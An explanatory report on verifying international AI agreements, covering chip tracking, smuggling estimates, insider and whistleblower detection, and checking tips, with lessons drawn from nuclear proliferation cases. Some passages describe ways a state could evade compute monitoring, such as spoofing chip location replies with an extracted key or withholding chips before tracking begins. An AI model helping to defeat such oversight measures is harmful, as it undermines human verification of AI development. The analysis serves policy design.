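In late September 2003, American and British intelligence discovered that a German ship, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that the parts were not on the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo. A search of shipping records alone would have missed them. DW reports that the Americans and British informed the German authorities, the shipping company was contacted, and a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port. Officials seized five containers at Taranto in southern Italy in early October.

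The police statement lists 25,442 parts of nine kinds from the containers. Three kinds, including the outer casings, number exactly 2,208 each. If a centrifuge takes one of each, the cargo held enough of them for 2,208 centrifuges, a little over a fifth of Libya's machines.

The parts were hard to identify as centrifuge components. When the police showed photographs of them to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge and said they could fit many industrial or household devices. Malaysian officials had some reason to stress this, because it supported their conclusion that the factory's managers had been deceived.

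Someone with the centrifuge's drawings could more easily have recognized what an order was for. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a delivery note for an aluminum tube 2,300 millimeters long and 212 millimeters across. The factory made each tube of this kind into two casings for a P-2 centrifuge. But an analyst would probably not have compared an order for ordinary aluminum with those drawings unless they already suspected Tahir.

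The searchers also missed some deliveries. According to an IAEA report quoted by the Mail & Guardian, a container of centrifuge parts was not seized and reached Libya in March 2004. It came from Turkey, and Libya quickly disclosed it, according to a Reuters story in the Business Recorder. Tahir told the police about two missed deliveries, one on the BBC China and one he arranged two weeks after the search, though these accounts may describe some of the same shipments. British analysts had been tracking Khan's dealings with Libya for more than three years by then.

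Even so, the seizure was useful because Libya was still deciding whether to admit to its program, and the Americans and British could now confront its officials with the parts. On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons program. The investigators had exposed an enrichment plant before Libya could assemble it, which satellite images could not have done.

### Searching four million trade records

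Khan's pursuers had secret intelligence. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot that tried to find suspicious nuclear trade using only publicly available information. NTI ran the pilot with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group that analyzes illicit networks. They used machine learning to sort trade data and looked at how companies were connected.

The software searched more than four million records and found 50 new leads for analysts to review. NTI says that automating data preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches. During the study, the US government added at least ten of the companies and people the project had identified to an export-control list.

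The ten listings are the best evidence that the method works, because officials outside the project also judged those companies or people to be a concern. But NTI doesn't report in its summary how many of the 50 leads were right or how many known traffickers the software missed. NTI acknowledges that trade patterns vary by region and that data are unevenly available. Its suggestion that it may one day be "impossible for a proliferator to evade detection" seems much too hopeful. The most important cargo on the BBC China was never recorded, so software that looks for patterns in trade records would have missed it.

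### Few makers, many buyers

The supply chain for AI chips is much narrower than the one for centrifuges. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main bottlenecks:

- TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
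- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Khan's associates could order centrifuge casings from a small workshop in Malaysia, but such a workshop could not make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret chip factory is infeasible today because it would need to be so large and complex. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings.

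The payments are also larger than those for centrifuge parts. Going by the prices Epoch AI cites, a recent chip with its share of the server costs roughly $30,000 to $50,000. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need $300 million to $500 million of hardware, and one with 100,000 would need $3 billion to $5 billion. American officials valued the BBC China's cargo at tens of millions of dollars.

But a large order for AI chips is not suspicious in itself. It was hard to recognize what centrifuge parts were for, but once investigators had, there were few innocent explanations. An AI chip is easy to recognize, but it does the same arithmetic for a bank, a university or a secret military project. The $3 billion to $5 billion would also be only about 1.5 to 2.5 percent of what Nvidia's data center business earned in 2025.

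Investigators would have less time, too. British analysts had three and a half years between first linking Libya to Khan and the seizure. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, says it installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips within weeks of getting access to the buildings.

### Could a million chips be missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership estimates to work out roughly how much AI computing could be hidden:

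- All AI chips counted: 20.2 million
- Chips matched to a company: 15.7 million
- Chips left over: 4.5 million, including 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners

They think that someone could also match much of the remainder to owners, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. By this reasoning, no hidden cluster could contain more chips than that.

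This limit is too loose to help much. At CoreWeave's data centers, each H100 accounts for about 1.47 kilowatts of IT power, so a million would draw about 1,470 MW. That is roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's March 2026 estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The chips would therefore probably be spread over several places. They could fill ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips, or a hundred of 10,000.

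The count is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips would then be smaller, because a newer chip can count as two or more H100s.

Nor did anyone follow each chip to its buyer. Epoch AI starts with chip makers' sales and divides them among customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and figures for capital spending. The 15.7 million can be rebuilt from a handful of companies:

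- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71 percent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, or about 14.3 million
- CoreWeave: about 0.85 million
- xAI, an AI developer: about 0.55 million

Small errors in these large shares can be as big as the number of missing chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own chips alone. The correction in the changelog fixed Epoch AI's failure to properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. That mistake had inflated the category by about a million, as much as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

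Most of the 3.36 million under other owners are probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. Tesla has said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025. An inspector with access to Nvidia's and TSMC's sales records could presumably make a much better list than researchers who rely on public statements.

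### An owner is not an address

Even with a perfect list of chip owners, a searcher would not know which buildings held the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover chips' locations, and it notes that American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. A chip's user may be in yet another country, because American export rules, as of early 2026, allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. An American company could therefore own a chip in Southeast Asia that a developer in China uses.

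Purchase records can show how many chips a company bought without showing where they all went. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 Nvidia H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. The Abilene site had about 250,000 installed by that September, which suggests that about half of the purchases went there. Oracle has other customers and other data centers, so the gap isn't suspicious, but the records of a company that was hiding something would have the same kind of gap.

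Chips can also be in transit. Nvidia often delivers first to a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. At the end of 2025, Nvidia itself held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures leave out. At any moment, a searcher who compared sales with working data centers would find many chips missing, most of them in warehouses or on trucks.

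### What chip smuggling has shown

American export controls test whether governments can trace chips. The United States has barred sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing in the country, and more than the 400,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Chinese customers bought from Nvidia through official channels.

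If these estimates are roughly right, buyers have got enough chips past the controls to fill several sites of 100,000 chips each. Researchers can tell that smuggling took place on a large scale, but they don't know the amount precisely, since the high estimate is more than five times the low one.

Trade statistics can point to possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3.2 billion consistent with smuggling. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, that sum would buy roughly 64,000 to 107,000 chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

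The comparison works only if one side keeps honest records. The smugglers were breaking American rules, and Chinese customs officials had no obvious reason to hide the imports. If China had signed an agreement limiting its own computing and wanted to cheat, it could leave the shipments out of its statistics. Even accurate trade data would show only that servers had entered the country, not which building they went to.

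In 2026 the US Department of Justice charged several employees of Supermicro, an American company that assembles servers, with shipping Nvidia servers to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers were worth at least $500 million and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Even $500 million would buy at least 10,000 chips, so this one alleged scheme could have supplied a hidden site of the size that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about. The charges are only accusations, but the case is useful partly because prosecutors can demand company records that outside researchers never see.

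Another allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. The missing chips may have gone to China. Inspectors could do the same simple check at any company, comparing the chips ordered with the chips on site, if they had access to the buildings. The check would show that chips were missing from a site but not where they went.

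### Chips made at home, and chips bought too early

Tracking exports can't account for chips that a country makes for itself. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, up from about 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI figures in the newsletter *Weekly* (2026). Some of these came from Huawei. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers because it sees no evidence of large sales abroad, but it doesn't break them down by company or site.

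For now, China seems able to make the processors in large numbers but lacks enough high-bandwidth memory to turn them all into finished AI chips. Foreign governments can monitor the supply of this memory more easily because its three main makers are in South Korea and the United States. That advantage may not last, because the Chinese company CXMT is working on its own high-bandwidth memory and could expand production substantially in 2027 and 2028.

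Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that the supply chain will stay concentrated in the coming years. Under the tracking system they describe, any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop production. The system could cover Chinese chips too, but only if China let the inspectors in. If a cheating state could take some chips from a known factory and report a lower output, it wouldn't need a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

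Chips bought before tracking begins are the more immediate problem. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.16 million puts China's total between about 1.45 million and 2.76 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an agreement had started then and China had declared 1.5 million, other governments could not have told from these figures whether the declaration was complete or left out more than a million.

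A state could fill a hidden site of 100,000 chips by holding back only about 15 percent of its smuggled chips, going by the median estimate of how many there are. A site of 10,000 would take 1.5 percent. If tracking worked from then on, the state would struggle to replace chips as they failed, so its hidden stock would slowly shrink. But the stock could still be useful for years, especially if better training methods let the remaining chips do more.

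### Can a chip report where it is?

Some researchers want to build tracking into the chips. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometers away. Signals travel more slowly through cables, which brings the real limit closer to 400 kilometers. A late reply is less informative, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

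The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key to prove its identity. If someone extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in its place while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first. They see it as an advantage that the method may reveal only a general area, since governments might not want to disclose exact locations. But a searcher would then know only that the chip was in one of thousands of buildings.

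An owner could also disconnect a chip from the network. The missing reports would be a reason to investigate, but the chip's last known location might be months old. Chips already sold without this feature, which a state could have put aside before an agreement began, would not report at all unless someone added a second processor to them.

Location checks for arms-control purposes are still a proposal. Seven of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of where chips are, but none is in force. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Their alternative, which could start immediately, is for inspectors to visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

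## Would insiders or stolen files expose a hidden AI project?

American analysts had known about the building at Al Kibar for a year or two before photographs of its interior showed them that it was a reactor. Insiders could expose a hidden AI project too, but many of the people working on it wouldn't realize there was anything to expose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. This is an informed opinion that nobody has been able to test, because states have not yet agreed to restrict AI research.

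### Who would know what the computers were for?

According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would have some information about an undeclared data center include builders, guards, suppliers, finance and legal staff, engineers, researchers and the officials who gave the orders. They would each see very different things.

| Group | What they would see | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
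| Builders | Cooling plant, power equipment, the floor plan | What the computers will do |
| Utility staff | A large, steady demand for electricity | Whether the customer runs AI, a factory or a bitcoin mine |
| Chip suppliers | The number of chips and the buyer's name | Where the chips end up and who uses them |
| Operators | The machines, and how busy they are | What a particular user is computing |
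| Researchers and managers | The work itself | Whether the state has declared it |

A builder's photographs of Al Kibar could reveal its purpose because they would show a grid of vertical tubes that made sense only in a reactor. Photographs of a secret AI data center would show rows of servers, which ordinary data centers also contain. Staff at the Malaysian factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts believed they were working for the oil industry, and a technician at a secret AI site might just as easily believe the customer was a bank.

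An agreement could make these people more useful as sources. If it required every large data center to be listed, a technician who saw that their workplace was missing could report it, even without knowing what the computers did. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work.

Many people can still know a project's purpose. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies had named for three well-known AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently, and the counts probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. But these were commercial products, and a government that cared more about secrecy than speed could use a smaller team.

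Some forbidden research would also need very little equipment. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and another leading model, DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s fit in one server, which no satellite search would find. Researchers would need far more chips to test their ideas at full scale, but until then the evidence would be mostly in their heads and on their laptops.

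### Whistleblower programs

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Three use technology in or around the chips, and much of that technology doesn't exist yet. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence, and governments could start using them fairly quickly.

A whistleblower could report an undeclared data center, a false declaration or an attempt to defeat monitoring equipment, but would need a safe way to do so. Encrypted messages offer little protection if an employer has put a camera behind the whistleblower's desk or tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that states regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported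 something.

Having every employee visit inspectors would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000, so the visits would have to concentrate on the most relevant people. The state might also send impostors or leave out people who knew too much. Inspectors could check the visitors against published research and test whether they knew what their jobs required. But a government with an entirely secret site would be unlikely to put its staff on the list of visitors. Inspectors would then depend on someone outside the program, such as a supplier's employee or a defector.

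Potential whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

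That program operates in a country whose laws protect people who report their employers. Someone who exposed a state's secret project might face prison or execution, and there might be no fine to fund a reward. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and his co-authors, acknowledges that rewards may look like paying citizens to defect. It also says some insiders might come forward without a reward because they feared what they were building.

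Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a state could staff a hidden project with loyal people and tell each of them very little.

### Interviews

Interviews can reveal things people did not mean to disclose. Two engineers might give different dates for the same training run, or a manager might be unable to explain what a group of chips was used for in March. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews partly because employers might stop their staff from contacting inspectors.

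Inspectors need access to the right people and evidence to check their answers against. Iranian officials changed their account of the centrifuge program in 2003 after samples from Natanz contradicted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by allowing inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might supervise the conversation to prevent misconduct, but few people would disclose a government's secret project in front of one of its officials.

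Baker and colleagues question how reliable interviews would be, because accomplices might lie well. Better lie detection would help, but they recommend against developing it because governments could abuse it. Scher instead lists it as an option and thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. He notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

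### Spies, intercepts and stolen files

National intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. They can recruit human sources, intercept communications and break into computers. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

Stolen files could reveal more about an AI project than photographs would. Training code, experiment logs or a schedule of who used which chips might show what the chips were computing, which a picture of a server doesn't. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so their work often leaves written records. An agency might also learn from messages about hiring or from payments for rented chips.

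Some evidence suggests that spies can get into the computing industry. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, and Scher doubts that AI companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state. But commercial companies have many customers, suppliers and internet connections, and a government would presumably protect a hidden project better. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that concealment can suppress the traces that cyber and signals intelligence rely on, and they don't estimate how small a site these methods could find.

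The nuclear cases give some reason to think that insiders or stolen files could expose a hidden AI project, but the evidence is uneven. Officials claimed that intercepted communications had revealed how many centrifuges Iran planned to install at Fordow, and inspectors later found the plant laid out for about that number. The theft of photographs from Ibrahim Othman's computer has been well reported, but no government has documented it. Nobody has shown publicly that an intelligence agency could use these methods to expose a secret AI project.

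Another weakness of intelligence is that the agency that collects it decides who sees it. In *Part III* of their study of AI chips with built-in monitoring, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect national agencies to look for cheating and probably report it to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. But the United States gave the IAEA its evidence on Al Kibar more than seven months after Israel bombed the site. Baker and colleagues add that other countries find it hard to check intelligence findings for themselves. A country without a strong intelligence service might have to trust that the United States and China would each watch the other closely.

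### How long can 1,000 people keep a secret?

A simple calculation shows why the number of insiders matters. Suppose each of *n* insiders has the same chance, *p*, of revealing the project in a given year, and that their decisions don't affect one another. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore:

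1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.1 percent, the results for one year are:

- 100 insiders: 1 − 0.999^100 = about 10%
- 1,000 insiders: 1 − 0.999^1,000 = about 63%

The risk also grows with time. For 100 insiders, it reaches about 39 percent after five years.

The figure of 0.1 percent is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated *p* from three real secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated *p* from the number of people involved and how many years the secret had lasted.

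All three rates were well below 0.1 percent. The table uses the highest and lowest of them in the formula above.

| Yearly chance per insider | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustration) | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 2.4% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (NSA) | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. That fits his highest leak rate, at which a secret shared by 1,000 people would have an even chance of coming out within about three years. At his lowest rate, reaching an even chance would take about 170 years.

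The rates could be too high or too low. Grimes deliberately counted too many insiders, including all 30,000 NSA employees, which makes each person look less likely to talk. But he used only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would probably lower the average rate.

The assumption that all insiders have equal access to the secret is the most doubtful one for a data center. If 900 of the 1,000 insiders are builders and guards who think the site is an ordinary business, only 100 can reveal its purpose. If each of those 100 has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the yearly chance of disclosure falls from 63 to 10 percent. The number of insiders also changes as construction crews leave and operators arrive. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that his original equation works only if that number stays constant.

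Insiders' decisions about whether to talk are linked, because they share the same bosses, the same surveillance and often the same beliefs. If each of 1,000 insiders independently had a 0.1 percent chance of talking within a year, their project would have a 63 percent chance of leaking. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects have completely loyal staff, who never talk, while each insider in the other half has a 0.2 percent chance of talking. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance that a project with 1,000 insiders leaks within a year falls to 43 percent.

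*p* also depends on what a person stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it, an idea that comes up in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*. Rewards and asylum are meant to raise *p*, while surveillance and harsh punishment lower it. Snowden talked even though he was likely to suffer for it, so the threat of punishment doesn't reduce *p* to zero.

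Finally, an insider can expose a project only if someone listens. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Others had raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study years before Buxtun exposed it in 1972. An employee of a hidden AI project might likewise complain only to people who already knew about it.

### What if AI does the research?

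Companies are trying to automate AI research, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a secret project. If each of 20 insiders had a 0.1 percent chance of disclosing it in a given year, the yearly chance of disclosure would be only about 2 percent. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification, and thinks automation would make it worse because a state could do most of the research with computers instead of people.

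Baker and colleagues think a hidden project would still involve some people, such as leaders, builders and maintenance staff. But maintenance staff are among the least likely to know what the computers are doing. Baker and colleagues also mention training AI systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. They acknowledge that the people running a project could remove this behavior, though those people would then be potential whistleblowers.

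### Following the researchers

American agencies were suspicious of North Korean nuclear staff visiting Syria before they found the building at Al Kibar. Tracking AI researchers might similarly help expose a hidden project while leading research still depends on scarce experts. Scher thinks probably thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could advance the most capable systems, few enough for governments to follow where they work.

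Some specialties are much smaller. A state would probably need experts in hardware security to defeat monitoring devices inside chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. If several of them left their jobs for the same unknown employer in the same month, an intelligence agency might investigate.

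AI researchers change jobs often, and one who leaves without explanation might simply have started a company. An unexplained move is therefore a weak clue to a hidden project, like a new building in a satellite picture. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for AI agreements. Only two of them include monitoring researchers' employment, and Scher worked on both.

Publications are easier to monitor than people. The IAEA already collects scientific papers to look for signs of nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same for AI. This would mainly catch people who continued forbidden research openly, perhaps because they objected to the ban. A team under orders to keep its work secret wouldn't publish. Its silence might be a clue, but it would be hard to distinguish from the silence of AI companies that keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

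These measures could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Scher warns that governments might use verification to repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. A scientist who knew the authorities were recording every job change might also be more afraid to approach a foreign inspector.

### Checking a tip

A tip is most useful when it contains details that someone else can check. Suppose an engineer says that a warehouse outside a certain town holds 10,000 H100s. Instead of searching the whole country, analysts can look near that town for an electricity supply that can support about 13 megawatts of IT power and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat. If the engineer supplies photographs, analysts can compare doors and vents with satellite images, as American analysts did at Al Kibar. They could also compare serial numbers on the servers with the manufacturer's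 sales records. Wasil and colleagues also suggest checking customs data for unexplained chip imports and financial records for large purchases.

Most of this would confirm only that the data center exists. To confirm a forbidden use, analysts would need evidence about the work done there. For example, if a stolen log shows a training run that began on May 3 and stopped for two days in June, records of the site's electricity use should show the same pattern. A matching account from a second insider who had never met the first would be even stronger evidence. But two reports are not independent if both sources heard the story from the same person, or if one intelligence agency supplied both.

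The source of an accusation also matters, because an accusation is weak evidence if the source is almost as likely to accuse an innocent site as a guilty one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 1 percent chance that a site is hiding something. If an employee with no apparent motive to lie would accuse a guilty site 5 percent of the time and an innocent one 0.1 percent of the time, that employee's accusation would raise the chance to about 34 percent. If a hostile government would accuse a guilty site 50 percent of the time and an innocent one 40 percent of the time, its accusation would raise the chance to only about 1.2 percent.

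A rival might send a false tip to delay a competitor's lawful project, or to get foreign inspectors into a data center that handles military secrets. An exile group might send one to discredit the government it opposes. Such a group could also mix good information with bad, as the NCRI did when it gave the right location for Natanz but described the wrong kind of plant. Inspectors should therefore check the details of a tip even if they distrust the source, and they shouldn't accept the rest of a story just because one part proves correct.

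Money can also tempt employees to invent allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for independently confirmed reports. Forged documents are another risk, especially for AI, because logs and code are ordinary computer files that a skilled forger could produce without building anything.

Inspectors may eventually need to enter a suspected site. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.
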